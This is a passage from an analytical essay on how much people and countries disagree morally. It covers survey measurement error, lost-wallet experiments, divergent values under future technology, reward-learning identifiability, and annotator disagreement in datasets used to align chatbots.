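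In the two imaginary countries where people rated how wrong it is to keep a found wallet, the average ratings were 6 and 4. The variance of the country means was 1 and the total variance was 2.67, so differences between the countries made up 37.5 per cent of the total. If a quarter of the total variance, about 0.67, came from people misreading the scale or answering carelessly, then without those errors the total would be 2 and the share would be 50 per cent.

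The online appendix to *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* gives the general correction. It amounts to

corrected share = observed share ÷ reliability

where reliability is the fraction of the total variance that is not error. In the example, 37.5 ÷ 0.75 is 50. Researchers can estimate reliability by asking people the same questions twice and correlating the answers.

Retests of single questions like those in the Global Preference Survey typically give correlations of 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting for measurement error at 0.6 raises country's share of the variation in altruism from 12.3 to 20.5 per cent, and at 0.5 it raises the share to 24.6 per cent. (If the retest covers only one country, the correction should apply only to variation within countries, and the 20.5 becomes about 19.) Even a very low reliability of 0.33 would only triple the share, to about 37 per cent. Country would account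 for half of the real variation only if three quarters of the measured variation were error. The survey's designers are therefore confident that people differ more within countries than between them, which seems right.

Nobody knows the reliability of the wallet measure, because estimating it would require handing the same employee a second wallet. Economic games give a rough idea, since repeated choices by the same player correlated at about 0.6 in one study and 0.36 in another. Correcting for a reliability of 0.6 would raise the wallet share from 11–16 per cent to 18–26 per cent, and correcting for 0.36 would raise it to 31–44 per cent. For a good questionnaire with a reliability of 0.75, the same correction would raise an observed share of 12.3 per cent to about 16 per cent.

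If wallet returns are the noisier measure, correcting for noise makes it harder to argue that differences shrink in behaviour. How much to correct depends on whether the aim is to measure people's honesty or how often owners get their wallets back. A clerk who forgets a wallet because the queue is long adds noise to a measure of her honesty, but her lapse still counts when measuring how many wallets are returned.

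Yes-or-no outcomes also discard information. Two employees may both fail to report a wallet, one after hesitating and the other without hesitating at all. Suppose the inclination to report follows a bell curve within each country, the countries' averages follow one too, and everyone above some threshold writes the email. A share of 11 to 16 per cent in the emails would then correspond to about 17 to 24 per cent in the underlying inclination. Questionnaires lose less information because respondents can choose among several points on a scale.

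Some errors have the opposite effect. A mistake that affects everyone in a country doesn't cancel out, so it can look like a cultural difference. In the Global Preference Survey's questions about risk and patience, all 2,507 Iranian respondents saw sums of money ten times larger than intended, and the researchers couldn't correct for this.

### Different people and different countries

The shares also come from different kinds of people. The Global Preference Survey was designed to represent whole populations, whereas the wallet experiment tested front-desk workers in large cities. Tannenbaum and colleagues repeated their analysis using only survey respondents who had jobs and lived in cities of at least 100,000 people. Trust and the belief that children should learn tolerance were still the best predictors of wallet reporting. This is some reassurance that the samples didn't distort those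 relationships, but we still don't know what farmers or pensioners would have done with the wallets.

The between-country share depends heavily on which countries are studied. If Cohn and colleagues had visited only the countries with the lowest and highest reporting rates, 14 and 76 per cent, the share would have been about 39 per cent. If they had visited two countries with reporting rates of 45 per cent, it would have been zero. This is a particular problem for the eight-country student survey by Vauclair, Fischer and Ferreira, who chose countries they expected to contrast.

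Even a random sample of countries leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a study samples 40 countries and finds a share of 12 per cent. If national averages follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 18 per cent, however many people the researchers interview in each country. With eight countries, it runs from about 6 to 36 per cent. A difference like that between 12 per cent for altruism and 16 per cent for wallets could easily be due to chance, whichever figure was larger.

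### Agreement in order, disagreement in level

So far, "smaller" has meant a smaller between-country share. The answer changes if it means that countries' rankings are more alike. By that measure, countries agree more about the trolley cases than about principles. In the study by Awad and colleagues, people in all 42 countries were most willing to sacrifice someone in Switch, then in Loop, then in Footbridge. Countries' rankings of Schwartz's ten value types were very close to the average ranking but not identical to it, with a mean correlation of about 0.9.

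But it is easier to agree on the order of three cases than of ten values, because three cases have only six possible orders and ten values have more than 3.6 million.

Countries can also rank the dilemmas in the same order but differ in how many people support each action, and these differences can look trivial when measured as the share of variation that lies between countries. Support for pushing the man off the bridge averaged 51 per cent across the 42 countries. If the national figures had a standard deviation of 10 points, country would account for only 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers, but about a third of the countries would be more than 10 points above or below the average. A researcher could truthfully describe those results as complete agreement on the order, a tiny effect of nationality or a serious disagreement about killing.

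Noise adds to the problem, because it makes countries look less alike when researchers compare how they order the cases, but more alike when researchers calculate the between-country share. The first effect appears in an earlier project, described by Awad and colleagues, that tested the trolley cases in 19 countries. People were more willing to act in Switch than in Loop in 17 of them, and leaned the other way in two. But the samples in those two were small, with a median of 39 people per case, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in either. When Awad and colleagues required at least 200 people per country, the exceptions disappeared.

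The wallet results also show agreement in order but disagreement in level. Countries where people more often reported empty wallets also tended to be those where people more often reported wallets with money. The rank correlation between the two sets of national rates was 0.939, so the differences in level are unlikely to result from how much money the researchers put in.

Any claim that differences shrink in action has to use the same measure for principles and actions, because switching measures can mislead in either direction. Comparing the between-country share for values with the order of the trolley cases would suggest that disagreement disappears in action, while comparing the order of values with the level of wallet reporting would suggest that it grows sharply.

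### A study that could settle the question

The best test would measure the same people at every level on the same moral topic, such as honesty about other people's property. Researchers could recruit representative samples in about 60 countries, without picking countries for contrast, and ask several questions about how important honesty is. They could then describe particular cases, such as finding a wallet or receiving too much change, and ask whether keeping the money would be wrong and why.

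Some weeks later, the same people would face similar situations for real. The survey company could, for example, overpay each person slightly for taking part and record who pointed out the mistake. One overpayment would be as noisy a measure as one wallet, so each person would need to face several situations, spaced far enough apart that they didn't suspect a test. An ethics committee would have to approve the deception, and the sums would have to be worth about the same in every country.

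The researchers would also need to repeat some of the questions and situations, preferably in every country, to estimate the reliability of each measure. Correcting for reliability could reverse the result. If the observed shares were 12 per cent for principles, 10 for verdicts and 8 for behaviour, the differences would seem to shrink. But if the reliabilities were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25, the corrected shares would be 15, 20 and 32 per cent, and the differences would have grown.

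It would help to ask about factual beliefs too. Someone who keeps an overpayment because she expects the company to lose any money she returns doesn't necessarily disagree about honesty. If countries differed less once researchers accounted for such beliefs, less of the disagreement would be fundamental.

Several existing studies have used parts of this design. Vauclair and colleagues measured values and verdicts in the same survey, but not behaviour. They also asked about prescriptive values, meaning what people ought to value rather than what they personally value. A country's average on these predicted its verdicts, but an individual's own answers didn't, so a study that asked only about personal values could miss part of how cultures differ. Fischer and Schwartz compared three datasets with different measures of values, which is a good way to check that a result doesn't depend on one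 questionnaire, but they didn't measure behaviour either.

Gold, Colman and Pulford compared verdicts with behaviour on the same kind of problem, using real economic losses, but in only two countries. Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues asked people at eight sites what makes someone good and then gave them a chance to cheat in private. Their study probably comes closest to comparing principles with behaviour, and its participants were far more varied than a student sample. However, eight sites are too few to estimate precisely how much of the variation lies between countries.

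## Would agreement on actions survive new circumstances and greater power?

Even a perfect study of who returns an overpayment would only measure people in their present circumstances. Two people who both return the money today might disagree about what to do if they were a thousand times richer or could redesign human experience. Nobody can run that experiment, so the evidence is mostly arguments, with some mathematics and machine learning experiments. In this section, people agree on actions when they would choose the same option from those open to them. This is closer to agreement in verdicts than in behaviour, because many of the options don't exist yet.

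### Why agreement might weaken

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, asks whether people in a far richer and more technologically advanced future would want the same things. One hopeful argument is that people with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is weak evidence, because these goods are useful for almost any purpose. In their example, hedonists judge a life by how pleasant it is, and preference theorists judge it by how far the person gets what she wants. Both would cure a woman's arthritis, though neither thinks healthy joints are good in themselves.

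Hedonists and preference theorists can agree on what to do while there are still diseases like arthritis to cure. Once people have secured health and wealth, each group will turn to what it values for its own sake, and better technology will let it pursue that more precisely. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become a kind of uniform bliss in which the person hardly wants anything, and a preference theorist would see little value in that. The two groups could agree on a long list of priorities, starting with easily cured diseases and extreme poverty, and still reach a point where the best future for one rules out the best future for the other.

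The national commission on research ethics ran into a small version of this problem when it split over risky research on children.

People also have practical reasons to conform. Someone with very unusual moral views risks disapproval and may find it harder to cooperate or trade with others. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. If people agree only because of outside pressure, they may stop agreeing once they are powerful enough to ignore it. But the Mormon example shows that pressure can change what people sincerely believe, and those beliefs may well outlast the pressure.

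Agreement may also break down as people reflect more, since they have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start at the same spot and each go 10 metres must still be close together, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. With a hundred times as much reflection, their views would end up about ten times as far apart. However, the model assumes that each step is equally likely to go in any direction, so the divergence is partly built in. If good arguments pull people the same way, more reflection could bring them closer.

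Scott Alexander made an earlier version of the argument in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018). People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, Scandinavian countries rank happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank happiest when researchers ask how much positive emotion people feel. Two people may have learned the word "happy" from the same clear examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain. They might agree on almost every comparison for years before finding that they disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

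Alexander thinks people learn morality in much the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor, so you can't tell from these everyday cases which principle a person has learned. Alexander compares the principles to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a track for several stations, where a passenger doesn't need to know which one she is on, and then run to opposite ends of the map.

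Alexander acknowledges that the comparison with arms and grips probably understates the problem. The person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, but a utilitarian might want to convert all the matter in the universe into nerve tissue that feels euphoria, which a religious believer would find abominable. The same conflict can arise within one person. Someone who has always expected pleasure and human dignity to go together may be horrified by any future that maximises just one of them.

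### How much each side would lose

Whether such disagreements matter depends on how much people would lose if someone else made the decision. Regret measures this:

regret = value of the best available option − value of the option chosen

The same person's values determine both terms. Suppose Leila and Piet must decide how to spend a large gift to a town. Leila values only pleasure, and Piet values only satisfied preferences.

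| Option | Value to Leila | Value to Piet |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic | 10 | 9 |
| A library | 6 | 7 |
| A music festival | 5 | 3 |
| Permanent bliss, with hardly any desires | 1,000 | 2 |
| Every ambition achieved, with hardly any enjoyment | 3 | 1,000 |

At first only the clinic, the library and the festival are possible. Leila and Piet rank them in the same order and both choose the clinic, so neither has any regret. Then new technology makes the last two options available. Leila now wants permanent bliss and Piet wants every ambition achieved. If Piet decides, Leila's regret is 1,000 − 3, or 997. If Leila decides, Piet's regret is 1,000 − 2, or 998. Either way, the person who doesn't decide loses more than 99 per cent of what was possible by their own standards.

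Neither of them has changed their values. The correlation between their ratings is 0.87 for the three ordinary options and −0.26 for all five, so someone who had studied them before the new technology would have found two people who largely agreed. (The regrets of 997 and 998 don't show that Piet would suffer slightly more than Leila, because pleasure and satisfied preferences have no common unit.)

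The example depends heavily on the figure of 1,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and they defend this assumption in a companion essay. If each extreme option were worth only 12 to the person who favours it, Leila and Piet could settle for the clinic and lose just 2 and 3 points. Many people may have values more like this. Someone who wants a comfortable life, a healthy family and an interesting job may see little further benefit in a galaxy redesigned to her taste. So it matters whether people's values level off in this way, which the surveys and games discussed so far were not designed to test.

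### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Researchers in machine learning have studied a precise version of this problem. In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* assigns a number to each thing a system might do or bring about, and the system learns to act in ways that earn a high total. A reward function for a task like driving well is hard to write down, so researchers often try to infer one from a skilled driver's behaviour. But more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour.

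Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example in which a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but a system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the system goes to A and the user is satisfied, so watching it could not reveal the mistake. If A becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, which the user likes least.

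Their solution is to compare the reward functions directly. They first remove certain differences that can never affect the best behaviour, such as adding the same amount to every reward. They then calculate the correlation ρ between the two functions over a wide range of possible events, which stays the same if one function's rewards are all doubled:

distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most this distance times a factor that depends on the size of the rewards, how much the future counts, and how well the comparison covers the events the system will meet. The guarantee holds even in environments where nobody has tested the system, provided the comparison covers what happens there.

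Leila and Piet's ratings show why it matters which options a comparison covers. The distance formula alone gives 0.26 for the three ordinary options (clinics, libraries and festivals) and 0.79 for all five. Similar ratings for the ordinary options therefore don't guarantee similar ratings for bliss machines.

A large distance doesn't always cause harm, though. Gleave and colleagues imagine an environment that moves to a random state whatever the system does. All behaviour is then equally good, so regret is zero however different the rewards are. Something similar is true of people with very little power. If Leila can't affect what happens to the town, her disagreement with Piet doesn't harm him.

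*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. With most kinds of data, the remaining uncertainty is harmless if the system acts in the environment the data came from, because the same behaviour is optimal under all the remaining reward functions. In a different environment, the same uncertainty can be disastrous.

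Suppose a system has to choose between a safe option worth 3 and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. One reward function assigns the outcomes values of 4 and 6, and another assigns them 0 and 10. The gamble is worth 5 on average under both functions, so the system would choose it under either one. If the environment then changes so that the gamble always produces the first outcome, the system would still choose the gamble under the first function, where it is worth 4, but would choose the safe option under the second, where the gamble is worth 0. Any two values that average 5, including 1,000 and −990, would have led to the same original choice.

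Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever an action has different consequences in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly could give that action any value. The proof assumes that rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. The result describes the worst reward function the data allow, and a typical learning method might do much better.

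Learned rewards can survive a moderate change. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), researchers inferred a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft, then added wind to the simulation. A system trained on the same reward function in windy conditions still performed well. So it is reasonable to expect people who behave alike today to behave alike in similar circumstances tomorrow. There is less reason to expect this in a world where people can edit their own desires, because that is a much larger change.

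Research on language models gives some idea of what happens as a system gets better at pursuing a goal. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then use its scores to select answers or to train a language model. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size for each task. The 25 models in each set learned from the same data and differed only in the random choices made during training. They were almost equally accurate on familiar examples.

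The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of 16 answers. On a summarising task and a conversation task, two reward models with different initial training picked different answers more than half the time. The reward models also agreed less about a language model's answers after the researchers trained it to score highly on one of the reward models, and agreement fell furthest when they let the language model move far from its original behaviour.

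The reward models differed on how good an answer was, as well as on which answer ranked first. Models with different initial training gave noticeably lower scores to each other's top-ranked answers. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for ten reward models trained on about 50,000 pairs of answers. They gave different scores to identical answers, and not only because some models gave higher scores overall.

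These experiments support the claim that hidden differences matter more when someone searches harder for the best option. But the reward models differed because of random variation in training, so we can't infer from the results how far apart two people with different moral principles would end up.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *ExpEvolve* (2026) contains a proof about a learner that has two hypotheses and can observe only one environment. Both hypotheses predict the same observations there but recommend different actions in a second environment. The learner will therefore choose the same way whichever hypothesis is true, and under one of them it must choose wrongly at least half the time, however long it observes the first environment.

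However, varied data can help. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin et al., 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave several rewards possible. Its method first picks environments that reveal different things about the reward, then picks the most useful feedback within them. With the same amount of feedback, this led to much lower regret in new environments than a method that didn't select environments this way.

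Demonstrations in two environments can be enough to learn rewards that transfer to new ones, if the two differ in the right ways. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs of this with a method that chooses the environments in which an expert should demonstrate a task. The method learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed.

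For research on cultures, this suggests that another thousand lost-wallet trials would reveal less about people's underlying values than observing them in a few very different situations. Researchers could compare what people do in a shortage and after a windfall, or with a neighbour watching and in private. The comparison with machines is limited because these proofs assume that an expert has a fixed goal and pursues it fairly competently. People make mistakes, and a shortage or a windfall may change what they value as well as reveal it.

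### Trade, reflection and ordinary decisions

People who disagree about the best future may still be able to trade. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic about trade than about everyone coming to share one view.

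Leila and Piet could agree to divide the town, with permanent bliss in one half and fulfilled ambitions in the other. If the values also divide equally, each gets about 501 points. Or they could design a life in which people get what they want and enjoy it. If this life were worth 700 points to each of them, their regrets would fall to 300. But if the best such life were worth only 300, they would do better to divide the town.

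A bargain is easiest when one side's wishes take few resources to satisfy. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly familiar society, while a minority wants the greatest possible total of well-being. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. A bargain is much harder if both sides always want more and each wants something very specific. So people with similar values sometimes have less to gain from trade than people with different ones. Two people who want to fill the world with worship of different gods can't both succeed, but either might bargain well with someone who mainly cares about forests.

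The *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* has an example closer to the present. Some people think a great future must remain recognisably human, while others think it should belong to radically different successors. Both groups want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they may disagree profoundly about what should come afterwards. The thread also raises the possibility of a compromise, which they would presumably be wise to discuss while they still need each other's help.

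Trade also requires some security and a spread of power. If a few people control everything, nobody may be left to bargain on behalf of other values. A majority could also ban things that matter a great deal to a minority and very little to anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out such threats, and each unit used this way does 100 times as much harm as any other unit does good. The harm then comes to 100 and the good from the other 99 per cent comes to 99, so the future is bad on balance. The ability of both sides to bargain may therefore not be enough if threats are possible.

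Commenters on Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* suggested more cautious approaches. One is to put different moral views on a common scale and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. If we treat Leila's and Piet's ratings as already on one scale, this rule selects the clinic, which both rate at least 9. This protects each of them from the other's ideal, but they both give up about 99 per cent of what they could have had. If the life worth 700 to both is available, the rule selects that instead.

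Another commenter would rather keep the world within situations that existing morality can handle. The idea is attractive, especially to anyone repelled by both bliss machines and joyless ambition. But it would work only if everyone able to create an extreme future agreed not to, including people who thought they were giving up something wonderful.

Reflection might also bring people together. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) considers two things that could happen when people have to restate their values using new concepts. Similar values might end up far apart because of small differences in how people restate them. Or quite different values might turn out to concern aspects of the same thing, and people would find they had agreed more than they thought.

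MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that reflection would be enough to bring about agreement. If there are objective moral truths, careful reasoners are more likely to find them, but these truths may be so strange or demanding that people ignore them or prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, people can correct every factual and logical error and still reach different conclusions. Even two people who became utilitarians would still have to agree on which of a vast number of possible experiences are best. This seems like a strong argument against expecting complete agreement.

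 It is weaker against partial agreement, since many present disputes rest on factual mistakes that better information could correct.

Most decisions will probably remain ordinary for some time. People will still have to run clinics, set taxes and return wallets, and their present agreement is a reasonable guide to how they will want to do so. But a high rate of agreement can hide a large loss. Suppose Leila and Piet make 99 decisions like the one about the clinic, each worth 10 points to Leila, and agree every time. Piet then makes one decision that includes the extreme options. They have agreed 99 per cent of the time, yet Leila has lost 997 of a possible 1,990 points, or about half. If only one decision in 10,000 included the extreme options, she would lose about 1 per cent of the possible points.

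Powerful people may also have little interest in pursuing a moral ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year, which is about 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return. This is weak evidence about people who might one day be millions of times richer. But if those people spent their wealth similarly, conflicts between their moral principles would affect their behaviour less than the argument about extreme futures implies, and conflicts between their personal interests would affect it more.

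## How much do people disagree when they judge what an AI system says or does?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on the opinions of people usually called annotators, and they collect a great many of these opinions. Annotators see several answers to the same request and pick the best. Each choice is a judgment about what an AI system ought to say, but it isn't behaviour in the way that returning a lost wallet is. Very little of the research on these judgments concerns what a system does.

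A choice between answers is also a less direct measure of moral opinion than a view on divorce, because it can also reflect taste in length and format. Suppose Leila and Piet both ask a chatbot whether to return a wallet, and each sees two answers. One says yes in a sentence, and the other says yes in a page with headings. If Leila prefers the first and Piet the second, they disagree about style, since both answers give the same moral advice.

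### Rating chatbots in many countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records both what people said they wanted from AI and how they rated real answers. The participants were 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited in late 2023 through a website for paid studies. They first used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much they agreed with statements about AI, for example that it should give factual answers. These are stated principles, but about AI rather than life in general. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness had average scores of 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. People disagreed more about how important it is for an AI to fit people's values (average 54, standard deviation 26).

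Each participant then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer from "terrible" to "perfect".

In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45 per cent chance of getting the top rating when it appeared beside three others picked at random. Chance alone would give it 25 per cent, so people agreed to some extent, but most still preferred another model. The models' ranking also varied by region. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven places among those from Africa.

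Much of this disagreement may have little to do with morality. People gave lower ratings to refusals and to reminders that they were talking to an AI, and higher ratings to longer answers. Random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings, so some of the regional differences are probably noise. Participants also wrote their own messages, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. A model that handled abortion badly would get lower ratings in the United States even if everyone judged its answers alike.

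To reduce this problem, Kirk and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical messages. In one group, seven religious and seven irreligious people had all asked whether God exists. Ratings still differed within such groups, so the choice of topic can't explain all the disagreement. But 14 people are too few to show much about differences between countries.

PRISM also allows a direct comparison between people's general views and their judgments of particular answers. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite answer had done on the qualities from the survey, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with the same people's survey answers. They were also higher and less spread out, but high ratings are to be expected because each person was rating the answer they had just picked as the best of up to four. Even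 people who had picked completely different answers would be likely to rate them highly, so the ratings are weak evidence that people agree more about a particular answer than about AI in general.

### Answers that nobody gets to choose

Annotators can only disagree about the answers they are shown. For example, if a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, a religious annotator might want an answer that draws on faith, while a secular one might prefer one that says healing takes time. If all four answers they see are secular, the two annotators may well pick the same one, and the researchers will record an agreement.

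In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared AI answers to everyday requests on two dimensions on which countries differ in the World Values Survey: traditional against secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression (individual autonomy). Four answers generated in the usual way included at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one survival answer 30 per cent of the time. Asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 per cent.

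The researchers then wrote and selected answers that did differ. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and chose one of four answers to each: two from opposite ends of a value dimension, a balanced answer, and a model's default answer. The researchers left out choices of the default answer, scored the rest 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant dimension, and averaged each person's scores.

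In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial number fell in each of the four combinations of values, so every country had people who preferred traditional answers and people who preferred secular ones. The 21 language models in the study were much more uniform and, in English, nearly always leaned secular and towards self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people's scores leaned at least as far towards both secular values and self-expression as the models' lowest scores.

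Some of the spread among people must be noise. About 70 per cent of the requests concerned these two dimensions, so a typical participant made perhaps seven choices on each. If people picked at random among the three scored answers, their averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise doesn't explain the models' lopsided answers, but it makes it hard to tell from the scores how much people disagree.

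Zhang and colleagues used the more varied method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, instead started from a survey of values in 92 countries and generated about 500,000 artificial preferences between answers, meant to represent people in 20 of those countries. This is much cheaper than hiring annotators, but it assumes that you can tell from people's stated values which answers they would choose. The weak correlations in PRISM are a reason to check that assumption before relying on it.

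### When the principles agree and the annotators don't

Developers can also ask people for principles and have a model apply them. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants voted on a starting list of statements and added their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Most statements attracted broad agreement, but the voting software identified two groups that disagreed on matters such as whether an AI should put the needs of marginalised communities first. The organisers built their "public constitution" from statements that both groups supported, so the document shows more agreement than the vote did.

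It also leaves open how much people would agree when applying the rules. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) took 21 principles from the starting list, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and compared them with choices that human annotators had already made in two public datasets. For each pair of answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer fitted each principle better, or whether neither did. The paper counted a consensus when at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. In the rest, there was either a consensus or no principle favoured either answer.

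Where there was a consensus, annotators in Anthropic's dataset chose the other answer 28.9 per cent of the time. In a dataset from Peking University, they did so 14.4 per cent of the time when choosing the better answer overall, and 20 per cent when choosing the more helpful one.

These figures measure disagreement between annotators and a list of 21 principles, and they probably overstate how often people reject principles they hold. The annotators weren't working from the list, and may have cared about something that isn't on it or clicked carelessly. A consensus may rest on only one of the principles. It also depends on GPT-4o's reading of them, which would explain why GPT-4o contradicted the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time when it acted as the annotator. Two models from other companies contradicted it 9 and 16 per cent of the time in Anthropic's dataset, still much less often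 than people did. Either language models share a way of reading principles that people don't, or the human choices contain a lot of error.

Buyl and colleagues also worked out which principles tended to win when two conflicted. In Anthropic's dataset, annotators' choices most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often favoured helpfulness, obedience and free speech. But these choices came from a part of the dataset about avoiding harm, so the task itself may have produced that order. The Peking University data support this suspicion, because about a third of the pairs of principles switched order when annotators chose the safer answer instead of the better one.

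Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, concludes that aligning an AI with principles always involves interpreting them, which is close to what Dworkin and Sunstein argued about judges. Razeghi treats choices against a consensus as misreading or ignoring the principles, which seems too harsh on annotators who were following different instructions. Fixed pairs of answers also leave out much of what a system could do, such as asking a question first. People who disagreed about two confident answers might all have preferred the question.

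### Criteria written for a single request

General principles may be too vague, and people might agree more if they wrote rules for a particular request. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar approach, in a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and about a third were in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of up to 20 requests, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

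People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about the limits of speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent measures how often participants agreed with the model, not with each other. Assuming it counts pairs of answers, the same figure could come from groups with different levels of internal agreement. If 80 per cent of participants sided with the model on each pair, two participants picked at random would agree with each other only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the participants were unanimous but differed from the model on a fifth of the pairs, the figure would still be 80 per cent. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had previously trained the model on human preference data,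 so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), analysed the criteria that the same participants had rated for each request, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests with about 15 criteria each.

Even at this level of detail, the criteria often conflicted. One request was for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for leaving out moral and religious commentary, and another called for explaining the Islamic context. In another request, a manager who thought women too emotional for leadership asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone received positive average ratings. (Some of these averages may come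 from one person, because nobody else saw the criteria that a participant added.)

Hitzig and colleagues then used the criteria to score new answers to 140 of the requests. When 982 people ranked those answers, they preferred the higher-scoring one in a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50. As in the wallet research, averages were easier to predict than individuals, and the scores matched the order of the crowd's average ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs.

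The test was hard because all the new answers were versions of one that people had already ranked highly. Scores that were further apart also predicted choices better. Still, if agreeing on what a good answer should contain were enough to settle which answer is best, we would expect a figure well above 60 per cent.

### Agreement by leaving the decision to the user

The most optimistic evidence comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord et al., 2024) proposes asking people what they would pay attention to in a particular situation, instead of which side they are on. Each answer becomes a "values card". Other participants then say whether one card is wiser than another for that situation, and their judgments form a network called a moral graph. If many people think that helping a frightened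 teenager find someone she trusts is wiser than quoting rules to her, the graph will point from the card about quoting rules to the card about helping her.

"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" asked 500 Americans which values should guide an AI's response to three deliberately divisive requests, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It combined their answers into a graph of which values they judged wiser than others. The paper reports wide agreement across political lines, and 89 per cent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest.

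That is an impressive result on such a subject, but people can think a process is fair and still dislike its outcome. The participants also compared considerations rather than finished answers. Two people may both want a chatbot to help the girl reflect on her faith, but one may expect this to lead her away from an abortion and the other may expect her to make up her own mind. They would discover their disagreement only when they read the chatbot's answer.

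Another, more encouraging explanation is that a chatbot giving advice doesn't have to decide whether the girl should have an abortion, because she will decide that herself. People who would vote against each other in a referendum can therefore agree on a good answer. The hospital committee that couldn't agree about blood transfusions got around its disagreement the same way. Several of the criteria that Hitzig and colleagues collected also don't require the chatbot to settle the question. When judging answers about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants mostly wanted arguments on both sides and evidence from real trials, and they rated a one-sided answer negatively.

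This kind of agreement depends on the AI system only having to talk. A system that allocates a kidney has to choose who gets it, so it can't just present both sides.

### How models handle human disagreement

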